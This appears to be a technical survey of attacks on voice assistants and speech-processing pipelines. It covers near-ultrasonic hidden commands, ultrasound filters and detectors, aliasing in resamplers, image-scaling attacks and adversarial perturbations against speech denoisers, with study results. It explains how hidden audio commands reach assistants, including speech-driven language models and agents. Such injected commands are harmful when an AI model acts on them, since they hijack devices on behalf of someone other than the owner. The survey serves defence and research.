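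The attacker does not always have to be nearby. In *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (NUIT)*, Xia, Chen and Xu (2023) hid commands in sound that the victim's own loudspeakers can play, for instance from a video or an app. They used frequencies between 16 and 22 kHz, which most adults hear poorly or not at all.

Of the 17 devices Xia and colleagues tested, 10 responded to commands from their own loudspeaker and 16 responded to commands from another device. The exception was again the iPhone 6 Plus. A device attacking itself had less than a second for the command, because assistants turn down their own volume after detecting the wake phrase. Only three iPhone models could be made to attack themselves without replying aloud.

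How far the commands carried depended on the loudspeaker. A phone playing them usually had to be within a few centimetres of its target, whereas a television reached one phone from 4.6 metres. In café noise, a phone 25 cm from the source carried out 40% of the commands. MP3 compression discards much of the sound above 16 kHz, and no MP3 file delivered a full command to Siri, though some did to other assistants.

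These results contradict a 2017 prediction by Zhang and colleagues, who expected carriers below the filter's cut-off to fail because the carrier would remain in the recording and spoil the recovered voice. Such carriers may have worked because the recording is later down-sampled for the recogniser, which usually removes the carrier. Zhang and colleagues also avoided the range from 18 to 20 kHz because children can hear it. Xia and colleagues concede that some young people may hear their signals, so "inaudible" is less accurate for this attack than for true ultrasound.

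More recent work has moved from voice assistants to language models, and *Sirens' Whisper* (2026) reports that near-ultrasonic delivery still works against those that take spoken input. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) adds evidence about bystanders, which the early studies mostly lacked. It collected 600 judgements from people exposed to three kinds of hidden audio, indoors and outdoors, while using AI agents. Participants seldom noticed or understood the inaudible kind.

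### Keeping ultrasound out of the circuits

Ultrasound is distorted before it reaches the filter, so an obvious remedy is to keep it from reaching the component that distorts it. Zhang and colleagues recommended microphones that suppress ultrasound, and cited the iPhone 6 Plus microphone as one that resists the attack well.

Xia and colleagues found a less encouraging explanation when they played increasingly loud tones to the iPhone 6 Plus and an iPhone X and measured the output. The iPhone X began to distort at a level 42 decibels lower than the iPhone 6 Plus did. They concluded that the iPhone 6 Plus has a low-gain amplifier, which amplifies less and so stays in the range where its response is nearly linear.

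Low gain also makes a phone worse at picking up its owner's voice. When the researchers played a quiet, ordinary spoken command from 50 cm, the iPhone 6 Plus woke 10% of the time and never carried out the command, while the iPhone X and XR succeeded every time. Low gain is therefore a poor general defence. This finding does not count against blocking ultrasound, because a microphone could in principle be insensitive to ultrasound and still sensitive to speech.

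An electrical filter between the microphone and amplifier could do this. Ning, Wang and Tang (2025), in *MetaGuardian*, explain that such a filter is hard to add to existing products because the circuits sit inside closed chips and vary from model to model, and an external filter would need its own microphone and power supply. Xia and colleagues locate the nonlinearity in the amplifier, but Zhang and colleagues found the copied tone in the microphone's own output. If the microphone contributes much of the distortion, an electrical filter after it also comes too late.

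Ning and colleagues avoid the problem by filtering the sound while it is still in the air. Their device is a small piece of 3D-printed resin that fits over the microphone opening and needs no power. It contains cavities that absorb sound near their resonant frequency:

*f*₀ = *c* / 4(*h* + *r*)

Here *c* is the speed of sound, *h* the depth of the cavity and *r* the radius of its neck. For a resonance at 25 kHz, the depth and radius add up to about 3.4 mm. One such cavity covers a band of only 1 to 2 kHz, so covering 16 to 40 kHz would take about 13. Ning and colleagues needed only three because they placed the cavities 0.1 mm apart, which makes them influence one another and widens the band.

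They tested the device on nine products against three published inaudible attacks, and it blocked every case within the distances at which the original studies had reported success. This is the best result for any hardware defence described here, and the squared term helps explain it. If a filter cuts the amplitude of the ultrasound to a fifth, the copy falls to a twenty-fifth. An attacker could restore the copy with five times the amplitude, but this would also increase leakage. The tests took place under controlled conditions, so they do not show how much margin the filter has against a stronger source.

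UTSA, the university where Xia and Chen work, advises people who already own a vulnerable device to use earphones. It says these protect against near-ultrasonic attacks from one's own devices because their sound is too quiet to reach the microphone. In the same statement, Chen says that manufacturers would have to fix the nonlinearity itself.

### Detecting the traces of distortion

Software cannot undo the distortion, but it can check for signs of it. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on ten recordings of "Hey Siri", half ordinary and half ultrasonic. It classified all 14 remaining recordings correctly. The test was small and used only one phrase and synthetic voices. It shows that the two kinds of recording can differ, but it provides little evidence of how well the classifier would work in daily use.

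Roy and colleagues based their detector on the term ½*Bv*². Squaring a voice produces some energy below 50 Hz, where human speech has almost none. Fans, air conditioners and wind also produce energy in this range, so the team checked whether it rises and falls with the energy at the voice's fundamental frequency, the lowest frequency in a voiced sound, as it should if it comes from *v*². They also used the fact that a square is never negative, which pushes the peaks of the recorded wave to one side.

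The researchers gathered five hours of human commands and seven hours of attacks. They report that their detector had 97% precision (the share of alarms that were real attacks) and 98% recall (the share of attacks that it caught). They also tried to defeat the detector by adding noise to hide the trace. The detector still performed well, because noise strong enough to mask the trace also raised the low-frequency energy, which revealed the attack. They could not prove mathematically that every such attempt must fail.

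The detector's precision would be lower in a home. It raised a false alarm on about 4% of genuine commands, assuming the number of commands was proportional to the hours of recording. Most households will never receive an ultrasonic command, so nearly all the alarms in homes would be false.

Near-ultrasonic attacks leave a more direct clue because the carrier is low enough in frequency to survive in the recording. Xia and colleagues split the recording at 16 kHz, square the upper part and measure how closely it matches the lower part. A close match means the speech is a copy of the high-frequency signal. The method made no errors on 300 recordings, 100 of a person and 200 of attacks, but all of them were for one phone model. The researchers also had to simulate the defence because commercial assistants do not give outsiders access to their software.

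Such a detector has to run before the software down-samples the audio to 16,000 samples a second, because down-sampling removes the upper frequencies. The method also fails against carriers far above the hardware filter's cut-off, because they never reach the digital recording.

Ultrasound weakens faster than audible sound as it travels, so devices with several microphones can also detect an attack by comparing the signal at each one. Zhang and Ji, two of the DolphinAttack researchers, used five microphones to detect attacks with 99% accuracy and identify the attacker's direction with 97.89% accuracy. Roy and colleagues had tried a similar idea and found it effective until they aimed two ultrasonic beams at the device from opposite sides, which evened out the difference between microphones. Zhang and Ji list conditions such as distance, angle and background noise, but not two sources at once.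 Many phones and watches also have too few microphones for the method.

All kinds of detectors have practical problems. Ning and colleagues argue that detectors based on signal features often fail on new devices because microphones differ in sensitivity and frequency response. Xia and colleagues say that a specially shaped signal, such as their own, can evade the earlier single-microphone detectors. Some systems respond to an alarm by switching the assistant off, so an attacker can stop the owner from using it.

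*SUAD* (2025) proposes jamming the attack instead. The defender plays an ultrasonic signal that disrupts the hidden command inside the microphone without affecting ordinary speech. The signal must work no matter when the command starts or which carrier frequency it uses.

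## What can go wrong when audio is down-sampled?

Down-sampling from 48,000 to 16,000 samples a second is safe only with a good anti-aliasing filter. If the software skips the filter or uses a weak one, frequencies above 8,000 Hz reappear as lower frequencies in the range the recogniser uses, and it can't distinguish them from sound that was really there.

### The arithmetic of aliasing

Suppose a recording contains a 10 kHz tone and the software simply keeps every third sample. At 48,000 samples a second, the tone moves through 75° of its cycle from one sample to the next. From one kept sample to the next it moves three times as far, 225°. A step of 225° forwards ends at the same point as a step of 135° backwards, and at 16,000 samples a second a step of 135° belongs to a 6 kHz tone. The kept samples of the two tones are identical:

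| Kept sample | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kHz tone | 1 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | −1 |
| 6 kHz tone | 1 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | −1 |

The other frequencies in the discarded range shift in the same way. A frequency *f* between 8 and 16 kHz reappears at 16 − *f*, and one between 16 and 24 kHz reappears at *f* − 16. A tone at 22 kHz, which hardly anyone can hear, also becomes a 6 kHz tone. The false tone is as strong as the original.

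### What a real filter lets through

An ideal anti-aliasing filter would remove the 10 kHz tone and leave silence. A real filter calculates each output value from a limited number of neighbouring samples, and the fewer it uses, the more gradually its attenuation increases with frequency. The table shows the calculated leakage of a common short design (a Hann-windowed sinc filter) that spans about 36 samples, with a cut-off at 7,920 Hz.

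| Original tone | Reappears at | Amplitude with no filter | Amplitude with the short filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.2 kHz | 7.8 kHz | 100% | about 40% |
| 9 kHz | 7 kHz | 100% | about 14% |
| 10 kHz | 6 kHz | 100% | about 0.5% |

The leak is large just above the cut-off and almost gone 2 kHz higher. It also falls in a part of the spectrum that matters little to a recogniser, since the range from 7 to 8 kHz covers only about 5% of the mel scale below 8 kHz.

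Cruder filters do much worse. Averaging each group of three samples, for instance, leaves the 10 kHz tone with about half its amplitude. Some speech synthesis systems have used such shortcuts in training, where speech is down-sampled so that a second network can assess its lower frequencies. *Avocodo* (2022) reports that some earlier systems kept evenly spaced samples without filtering, and others averaged. In its test of an eightfold reduction, keeping evenly spaced samples folded high frequencies into the low ones, and averaging distorted the voice above 800 Hz. This code was for training speech synthesisers, so it is not evidence that deployed recognisers have the same flaw.

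### How resampling libraries differ

Programmers rarely write these filters themselves. They call a library, and each library strikes its own balance between speed and accuracy.

The Python audio analysis library librosa uses a high-quality filter by default, but its developers warn that four of the alternatives can cause aliasing. The C library libsamplerate offers three converters with proper filters and two very fast ones that its developers describe as poor in quality. One of the fast ones draws a straight line between neighbouring samples and reads new values off it. When the sampling rate falls by a factor of exactly three, each new value can coincide with an old sample, in which case the converter keeps every third sample without filtering.

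The widely used media toolkit FFmpeg has two resamplers, its own and SoX. With default settings and an output of 16,000 samples a second, FFmpeg's own resampler halves the amplitude at 7,760 Hz, while SoX leaves everything up to about 7,280 Hz at full strength. These figures can't be used to compare the filters' sharpness, because they mark different points on a filter's slope. *SRC Quality*, from libsamplerate, uses a third point, measuring bandwidth where the amplitude has fallen to about 71%.

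Torchaudio, the audio library for the machine-learning framework PyTorch, uses a short filter by default, with the same dimensions as the one in the table above. In *Audio Resampling*, a tutorial for the library, Chen and Hira down-sample a steadily rising tone from 48,000 to 32,000 samples a second, and a false, falling tone appears in the spectrum of the result. A longer filter makes the cut-off sharper but takes more computation. Lowering the cut-off also reduces aliasing, but it removes some genuine high frequencies.

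The same recogniser may also receive slightly different audio on two phones. Android's *Sample rate conversion* lists four default resamplers, two of which use simple linear or cubic interpolation. Google recommends these two only where quality matters less, as with key clicks. But the choice of resampler also depends on how busy the processor is, and phone makers can substitute their own.

People usually accept a weak filter because it is faster, though that may no longer be a good reason. In a benchmark by the developers of python-soxr, the high-quality filter that librosa uses by default converted ten seconds of audio in 10.8 milliseconds, compared with 13.8 milliseconds for torchaudio and 794 milliseconds for the best libsamplerate converter. These developers have an interest in the result, and Pohlhausen and Bitzer (2025), in *Revisiting the Privacy of Low-Frequency Speech Signals*,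 found instead that librosa's default filter was slower than torchaudio's, though sharper. The results may differ because of the hardware or the sample rates.

### Can a recogniser use folded sound?

Some researchers protect privacy by recording conversations at very low sample rates, hoping that nobody can recover the words. Pohlhausen and Bitzer tested this by down-sampling speech to between 320 and 1,600 samples a second, with and without an anti-aliasing filter, and training speech recognisers on the results.

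With the filter, the word error rate on clear recordings ranged from 8.9% at the highest of these sampling rates to 86.9% at the lowest. Without it, the recognisers made significantly fewer errors at every sampling rate, so the folded frequencies carried usable information about the words. However, these recognisers had been trained on folded speech. On filtered speech at 800 samples a second, a model trained on ordinary recordings had an error rate above 100%, compared with 27.6% for the specially trained model. Error rates can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors. An ordinary recogniser would probably treat most accidental aliasing as noise. An attacker would have to choose high frequencies that fold into the normal pattern of speech, which the experiment did not test.

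Networks can also cause aliasing internally, because many contain layers that skip positions to save computation. *Structural Bottlenecks on Frequency Representation in End-to-End Audio Models* (2026) reports that this can make different frequencies hard to tell apart inside the model, more so at 16,000 or 48,000 samples a second than at 22,050 or 44,100. Most of the experiments used synthetic signals. An anti-aliasing filter in front of the model would not help, because it lets all of these frequencies through.

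### Pictures that change when they shrink

Researchers have exploited careless down-sampling to attack image classifiers. These classifiers accept pictures of one fixed size, such as 299 by 299 pixels, so software has to shrink larger ones first. In 2017, Xiao and colleagues discovered that a picture can show one thing at full size and something else after shrinking.

*Downscaling Attack and Defense* (Lohn, 2020) explains how an attacker can exploit bilinear interpolation, a common default method for shrinking images. Each pixel of the small picture is a weighted average of just four pixels in the large one, and the software ignores all the others. An attacker who knows which pixels the software reads can overwrite them with a second picture. Lohn hid a shark in a 3,744 by 6,660 pixel photograph of a sloth. Because the software reads only about 1.4% of these pixels, the classifier receives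 a picture of a shark even though a person looking at the photograph still sees a sloth.

Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023), in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, state the attacker's task as an optimisation problem. Given a visible picture *S* and a hidden picture *T*, the attacker looks for the smallest change Δ such that

|scale(*S* + Δ) − *T*| ≤ *ε* for every pixel,

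where *ε* is a small tolerance. Neither the classifier nor its training data appears in this formula. The attacker needs to know only the scaling algorithm and the target size, and Kim, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Decamouflage*, point out that few of either are in common use. Sometimes the size is enough. According to Quiring and colleagues, two popular libraries effectively pick single pixels when the large picture is an odd whole number of times the size of the small one, whichever of several algorithms the programmer selects.

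Aliasing also occurs in two dimensions, when software shrinks an image by skipping pixels. Altered pixels scattered across the image form a fine pattern with high spatial frequencies, and *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes how such frequencies fold into the visible range. As with sound, the remedy is anti-aliasing, which here averages over many neighbouring pixels so that a few altered ones have little influence.

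Lohn made 1,000 images by hiding a photograph of 299 by 299 pixels in a visible one of 2,000 by 2,000, and gave these images to the Inception V3 classifier.

| Photographs | Anti-aliasing | Visible picture identified | Hidden picture identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Off | 86.9% | none present |
| Attack | Off | 0.2% | 86.6% |
| Ordinary | On | 85.0% | none present |
| Attack | On | 82.1% | 0.3% |

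The attack succeeded almost completely without anti-aliasing, but with it the classifier identified the hidden picture no more often than chance. Anti-aliasing lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by about two percentage points, and Lohn adds that it can be orders of magnitude slower for large images.

The target size was critical to the attack. A second classifier, VGG16, shrinks its input to 224 by 224 pixels and never identified the hidden picture. Stray pixels from the attack still reduced VGG16's accuracy on the visible picture from 71.3% to 34.3%.

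Kim and colleagues note that a robust algorithm can still leave traces of the hidden picture, and that changing the algorithm may cause compatibility problems in existing software. They propose detecting attack pictures instead, and report 99.9% accuracy for a combination of three tests. One of these counts peaks in the picture's spectrum. Quiring and colleagues found this test ineffective because ordinary photographs have such peaks too. Their own version looks for peaks only at the positions expected from the scaling ratio, and it detected every picture whose entire content the attacker had replaced. It failed once the attacker adapted to it, but comparing pixels directly still worked.

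### Could the same trick work on sound?

Chen and colleagues proposed an audio version in their 2021 survey. They pointed out that speech software also down-samples; one model for the open recogniser Kaldi accepts only audio with 8,000 samples a second. A recording might therefore sound like one thing to a listener but be transcribed as another after down-sampling, whichever model the machine uses. They knew of no such attack and suggested it as a direction for research. A brief literature search found no later demonstration, but it may have missed one.

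In theory, this attack has some advantages. The attacker would not need to know the model, and most current recognisers use the same sampling rate of 16,000 samples a second. The length of the recording would not matter, whereas an image attack depends on the exact dimensions of the picture. Uploading the audio as a file would also preserve the attacker's samples exactly.

The ratio of original to reduced size is much less favourable to an attacker in audio than in images. *One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning* (2023), whose attack hides several pictures in one, confirms that the disguise improves as the large picture grows relative to the small one. Reducing a picture's width and height tenfold leaves one pixel in a hundred. Audio is reduced only in time, so going from 48,000 to 16,000 samples a second leaves one sample in three.

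Copying the image attack directly would therefore require overwriting a third of the recording. If the original has no sound above 8 kHz, a listener would hear it at two thirds of its amplitude and the hidden command at one third, with harsh mirror images of both at higher frequencies. The command would be half as strong as the sound meant to conceal it, and many listeners would probably notice.

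A hidden command would be harder to notice if it used only sound between 16 and 24 kHz, which most adults barely hear and which down-sampling folds into exactly the range that a recogniser uses. But down-sampling is linear, so the recogniser would also receive the original recording, and the command would have to compete with it. MP3 compression would also remove much of the command, as Xia and colleagues found with their near-ultrasonic commands.

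The filter is the larger obstacle for the attacker. Most of the information in speech lies below 4 kHz, and only sound between 12 and 20 kHz folds into that range. Even the short filter described above reduces such sound to well under 1% of its amplitude. The attacker would have to make the hidden part more than a hundred times stronger to compensate, but the maximum sample value of a digital file limits how strong it can be. The filter lets some sound through near the cut-off, but that sound folds to between 7 and 8 kHz, a band far too narrow to hold a sentence.

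The attack is therefore plausible only against software that down-samples with practically no filter. Common libraries offer such options, but their developers advise against them for quality audio. Poor filtering also makes ordinary recordings sound worse, which engineers may notice. By contrast, according to Lohn, two of the most popular image libraries, TensorFlow and OpenCV, were vulnerable by default.

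Even a good filter leaves some risk, because high-frequency addition depends on the filter to remove its distracting tone. A person who listened to the audio after preprocessing could in principle detect both kinds of attack. *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (2021) suggests such a check for the distracting noise but does not test it. The defender would turn the spectrogram back into sound and hear the command without the noise.

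### Aliasing at the converter

Aliasing can also happen earlier, at the analogue-to-digital converter. At 48,000 samples a second, a 42 kHz ultrasonic tone appears at 6 kHz unless an analogue filter removes it first.

Song and Mittal give about 20 kHz as the usual cut-off of that low-pass filter. At this cut-off, the simplest analogue filter, one resistor and one capacitor, would still pass about 43% of the amplitude at 42 kHz. In an experiment described in *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021), a filter of this type with a much lower cut-off, 250 Hz, greatly weakened the unwanted high frequencies but did not remove them. Real products probably use steeper filters, which weaken these frequencies further.

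Microphones with built-in converters largely avoid the problem. At 3.072 million measurements a second, they can correctly represent frequencies up to about 1.5 million Hz, well above the ultrasound used in any attack on voice assistants described so far. The risk then lies in the digital filter that lowers the rate afterwards.

Published attacks that use ultrasonic voice commands rely on nonlinear distortion, which Ning and colleagues locate in the amplifier, before sampling. This distortion is easy to confuse with aliasing at the converter. In their 2020 survey, Abdullah and colleagues write that the recorded ultrasound is "aliased down" below 20 kHz. Two measurements can distinguish the effects. Halving the ultrasound's amplitude halves the amplitude of an alias but reduces that of the copy made by the distortion's squared term to a quarter. Changing the converter's sample rate moves an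 alias to a different frequency but does not move the distortion copy.

A converter can produce both effects. In *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, a survey of attacks on sensors, Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2019) explain that converters contain nonlinear amplifiers and protective diodes, which can turn a high-frequency signal into a meaningful low-frequency one. The signal can be a radio wave instead of sound, because the wires between sensor and converter can act as an antenna. *A Framework for Evaluating Security in the Presence of Signal Injection Attacks* (2019) proposes a method for measuring this weakness and applies it to commercial converters.

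A developer can replace a poor software resampler with an update, but weak filtering at the converter is harder to correct because the analogue filter is part of the circuit.

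## Can noise reduction be turned against the system?

A low-pass filter applies the same cut-off to every recording, but noise reduction cannot rely on a fixed cut-off because speech and noise share many frequencies. The software has to estimate from the recording itself which parts are speech, so anyone who adds sound to the recording can influence the estimate. This makes noise reduction nonlinear, unlike filtering and down-sampling, so an added sound can change how the software processes the speech around it.

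### From the Wiener filter to neural networks

The Wiener filter, one of the classical tools, first estimates the strength of the noise, for instance from the pauses between words. It then splits the recording into frequencies and multiplies each one by a gain:

*G* = *S* / (*S* + *N*)

*S* and *N* are the estimated power of the speech and the noise at that frequency. The gain is 0.9 where the speech has nine times the power of the noise, so the sound passes almost unchanged, and 0.1 where the noise has nine times the power of the speech.

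The gain never exceeds 1, so the filter can only weaken sounds that are already there. An attacker might distort the noise estimate by playing a steady sound before a command, which would make the filter weaken parts of the command as well. This could spoil a transcript, but it could hardly change "turn off the lights" into "open the door". Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann (2025) make the same point in *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* and add that the risk grows as denoisers become more expressive (able to produce a wider range of outputs).

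Modern denoisers are neural networks trained on pairs of noisy and clean recordings. Makarov and colleagues compare three designs. A masking network calculates a multiplier for each frequency at each moment, much as the Wiener filter does, but their multiplier can also strengthen a component up to 2.8 times and shift its phase. A direct-mapping network outputs a complete new spectrum. A diffusion model adds random noise to the recording, then removes it in many small steps, using the original recording as a guide, to generate clean speech.

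An attacker who wants a Wiener filter to output a false command has to put a recognisable command in, and people nearby would probably hear it. With direct mapping, the input only needs to contain a pattern that makes the network generate the command. Experiments are needed to test whether such a pattern exists and can be quiet enough to escape notice.

### Turning speech into gibberish

Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, tested four open-source denoisers and found that they do not remove an attacker's perturbation, even though they are built to remove added noise. The attacker in this study has the model's weights and wants to make its output unintelligible.

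The researchers used a standard score that estimates intelligibility by comparing processed speech with the clean original. Their software adjusted the perturbation thousands of times to lower this score. This took about an hour on a graphics processor for a five- or ten-second clip.

To keep the perturbation inaudible, the software calculated the loudest sound that the recording could mask at each frequency and moment. Listeners in earlier studies had noticed perturbations that stayed within such limits, so the researchers lowered the limits by 12 decibels, to a quarter of the amplitude.

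The table shows how much each denoiser changed the intelligibility score, which runs from −1 to 1, in a room with echoes and faint background noise.

| Denoiser | Parameters | Change on ordinary audio | Change on attacked audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-SubNet+ | 8.7 million | +0.04 | −0.34 |
| FRCRN | 10.3 million | +0.06 | −1.03 |
| Demucs | 33.5 million | +0.03 | −1.08 |
| MP-SENet | 2.3 million | +0.04 | −1.26 |

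The attack also worked on recordings with almost no noise or echo to mask it. Full-SubNet+ resisted it better than the others only because the calculation that guides the attack became numerically unstable. Schwarzer and colleagues warn that attackers can work around this instability.

Fifteen audio and multimedia researchers then listened to clips from the three more vulnerable models, with the masking limits lowered by 16 decibels. They could transcribe almost none of the attacked output. Their accuracy was at least 46 percentage points lower than on the same kind of attacked audio before denoising, so the denoiser itself had made the speech unintelligible.

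The participants also compared attacked and original recordings side by side and had to say which of the two matched a third clip. They were right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The difference was not statistically significant, but a test with 12 pairs of clips could easily miss a small effect, and results varied considerably between people and clips. However, few bystanders will have the original recording for comparison or an audio professional's listening skills.

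To test over-the-air delivery, the researchers simulated how a room changes sound. They had to relax the masking limits by 6 decibels, which caused slight crackling, but the attack still severely damaged the output of every model except Full-SubNet+. It also worked with acoustics recorded in real rooms. The researchers assumed that the attacker knew the room's acoustics, and they did not model automatic gain control, compression or the nonlinear distortion of real loudspeakers, any of which might weaken the perturbation.

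Several other attempts failed. A perturbation made for one denoiser did no harm when used on another, which still improved the speech slightly. The effect was minor even between three versions of Demucs. A single perturbation meant to work on many sentences caused only a small loss of quality. An attacker therefore needs the weights of the right model and must know what the speaker will say, which rules out most live conversation. Schwarzer and colleagues point out that safety-critical radio traffic is an exception, because evacuation orders and air-traffic clearances use standard phrases.

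The researchers also tried to make the denoisers output a sentence of the attacker's choice. Judging by the intelligibility score, this appeared to work, but listeners could make out at most a faint, robotic hint of the sentence.

### Replacing the words

Makarov and colleagues report much more success in making a denoiser output a chosen sentence. They drew 100 random pairs from a collection of English speech, each with a noisy recording and a clean recording of a different sentence. The attack adjusted a perturbation to the noisy recording to bring the denoiser's output as close as possible to the clean sentence. All three denoisers used the same underlying network, so differences in their results should come from their design.

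Five versions of Whisper then transcribed the output. In the table, a low word error rate means the transcript matched the attacker's sentence. The tolerance is roughly how far the perturbation could exceed the calculated limit of audibility. All columns except "no limits" also include a cap on the perturbation's total energy.

| Denoiser | Error, no limits | Error, 20 dB tolerance | Error, no tolerance |
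|---|---|---|---|
| Direct mapping | 2% | 20% | 137% |
| Masking | not reported | 23% | 134% |
| Diffusion | 47% | 80% | not reported |

At the 20-decibel setting, the signal-to-noise ratio (the strength of the recording relative to the perturbation) was 12.9 decibels for direct mapping and masking, so the perturbation had a little under a quarter of the recording's amplitude. For diffusion, the ratio was 7.9 decibels, which means the perturbation was louder, yet the attack was less successful.

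The average of 20% for direct mapping probably understates how often the attack worked. The standard deviation was about 100 percentage points, which suggests that most transcripts were close to the target and a few were very far from it.

These results only partly support the idea that expressive denoisers are more vulnerable. Masking is more restricted than direct mapping but gave almost no extra protection. The diffusion model can generate entirely new speech, yet it was the hardest to control. Makarov and colleagues attribute some of this difficulty to the random noise that the model adds at each step. When they fixed the noise in advance and removed all limits on the attack, the error fell from 47% to 27%. An attack that averaged over many random runs might also do better, though it would need more computation.

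The two 2025 studies set very different limits on the perturbation, which may explain why they seem to disagree on whether an attacker can choose the words. Schwarzer and colleagues kept the perturbation 12 decibels below the calculated limit of audibility, while the successful attacks by Makarov and colleagues could exceed their limit by 20 decibels. The gap is 32 decibels, or a factor of about 40 in amplitude, although the groups calculated their limits somewhat differently. When Makarov and colleagues did not let the perturbation exceed their limit, their attack also failed.

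The groups also optimised for different goals. Makarov and colleagues minimised the difference between the output's spectrum and the target's, whereas Schwarzer and colleagues maximised an intelligibility score that poorly predicted whether people could understand the target. A better goal might make quieter attacks possible. The evidence so far suggests that an attacker can destroy speech with a perturbation that people rarely notice, but needs a much stronger one to replace it with the target. Makarov and colleagues did not test their perturbations on listeners, so it is unclear how noticeable they are in recordings that were already noisy.

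### Deleting faint sounds

An attacker can remove sound instead of adding it. *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* introduced the spectrum reduction attack in 2019. Software splits speech into its frequency components, deletes the faintest and rebuilds the sound from the rest. People can still understand the speech, but a recogniser may transcribe it wrongly. In the paper's title example, a recogniser transcribed "no evil" as "Kenansville". The attack is untargeted, and it was intended for dissidents who wanted to keep automated surveillance from transcribing their phone calls.

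The researchers tested six speech recognisers and one speaker identification service without knowledge of the models. For each of 1,000 common words, they looked for the smallest deletion that caused an error, using at most 15 queries. On five recognisers, they could cause errors in at least 85% of the words with no more distortion than a 2G phone call. Vowels were the most vulnerable sounds. Altering one speech sound could also cause errors in the words after it, because recognisers use earlier words to predict later ones.

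The researchers then played a phone conversation to 61 people. Average transcription accuracy was 98% for unaltered speech and 90% for altered speech. They conclude that the attack does not hinder understanding, because the difference was not significant at the 0.01 threshold they had chosen in advance (*p* = 0.024). It would have been significant at the more common threshold of 0.05, so the attack may well make speech slightly harder to follow.

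According to the 2019 study, the attack works because recognisers have learned to depend on faint components that the brain ignores, but a later experiment suggests a different explanation. In *Compensating Removed Frequency Components*, Wang, Sun and Li (2023) deleted the weakest 85% of components from each speech sound, which raised the word error rate of the open recogniser DeepSpeech from 21.7% to 59.7%. Adding faint random noise to the altered recordings lowered the rate to 32.2%. Random noise contains no information about the deleted components, so the loss of that information cannot explain most of the extra errors. More likely, DeepSpeech made them because it had been trained on little speech with such empty gaps in its spectrum.

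If so, recognisers that learn from more varied audio should resist the attack better. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022) supports this. On clear recordings, spectrum reduction did not significantly increase the errors of newer models as long as the signal-to-noise ratio stayed above 20 decibels. People could easily hear stronger versions of the attack. The study suggests that the attack works best on recordings that are already hard to recognise, so a phone call on a bad line may still be vulnerable.

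### Does noise reduction help recognisers?

Attacks on denoisers matter to voice control only if the system runs a denoiser before the recogniser. Older recognisers were trained on clean speech and worked better when software removed noise first. Many current models are trained on large amounts of noisy audio, and for them this benefit has largely disappeared.

Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025), in *When De-noising Hurts*, tested a widely used masking denoiser, MetricGAN+, with four recognisers: Whisper, Nvidia's Parakeet, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Parrotlet-a, a medical model. They used 500 recordings of mock medical consultations, both in their original form and with three types of noise added at three levels each, which gave 40 combinations of recogniser and condition. Denoising increased the error rate in all 40, by 1.1 to 46.6 percentage points. The table shows the results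 for loud background noise, such as equipment hum and distant conversation.

| Recogniser | Error on noisy audio | Error after denoising |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 8.8% | 25.8% |
| Parakeet | 10.9% | 16.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.3% | 12.3% |
| Parrotlet-a | 4.2% | 9.2% |

Even the recordings without added noise became harder to recognise. MetricGAN+ learns to maximise scores for how good speech sounds to people, and it may remove details that a recogniser uses. The result held across recognisers, but it covers only one denoiser and artificially added noise. *When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR* (2026) found the same pattern with a newer tool, SAM-Audio, which improved the quality of noisy Bengali and English speech but made Whisper's transcripts worse.

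There is some evidence that noise reduction can help. SLNG's *Improving Streaming STT WER Under Noise*, a benchmark from a speech-industry company, tested four commercial noise cancellers in front of the recogniser Deepgram Nova-3. Only one reliably reduced errors from background noise in both English and Hindi, and several configurations made transcripts worse. But when other people were talking in the background, the best result was a 30% reduction in English errors. This is plausible, because a recogniser that copes well with noise such as a running tap may still transcribe the wrong person.

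Providers give conflicting advice. Google Cloud tells developers to disable all noise reduction because it typically makes recognition less accurate, and Google's *Best Practices for Audio* repeats this for Google Assistant. OpenAI leaves noise reduction off by default in its real-time interface but says turning it on can improve speech detection and the model's performance. Chondhekar and colleagues point out that operating systems often suppress noise before an application receives the audio, so a developer may be using a denoiser without having chosen one.

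A separate denoiser is therefore optional in current voice control and often unhelpful. Calls and online meetings are more exposed to these attacks because noise suppression is common there and people listen to the output directly.

### Attacks through a denoiser and a recogniser

When a system uses both a denoiser and a speech recogniser, an attacker may need to know only the denoiser. The attack by Makarov and colleagues used no information about Whisper, but Whisper transcribed the attacker's sentence fairly accurately because the denoiser had produced ordinary speech. Other recognisers would probably do the same. The attacker therefore avoids the usual difficulty of transferring an attack from one recogniser to another, but still needs the denoiser's weights.

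An attacker who has the weights of both the denoiser and the recogniser can optimise a perturbation through the two networks together. Joshi, Kataria and colleagues (2022), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition*, did this with a recogniser for English audiobooks, placed behind a denoiser that they had trained to remove attacks. The system also added faint random noise to the audio. They tried to make it transcribe each of 100 recordings as a chosen phrase.

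| Largest change to any sample | Error against attacker's phrase, no denoiser | Error against attacker's phrase, with denoiser | Error against true words, with denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of full scale | 16% | 55% | 94% |
| 10% of full scale | 17% | 72% | 92% |

The denoiser made it much harder to obtain the chosen phrase, but the transcript was still almost entirely wrong. Joshi and colleagues describe the larger change as very noticeable.

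*Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* contains a further hint that perturbations can survive denoising. Schwarzer and colleagues tried measuring the attack's success with several neural networks, including Whisper. They rejected these measures because the attack learned to make the denoiser output noise that fooled the measuring network without necessarily making the speech unintelligible to people. Fooling the network would be enough for an attacker whose target is a speech recogniser.

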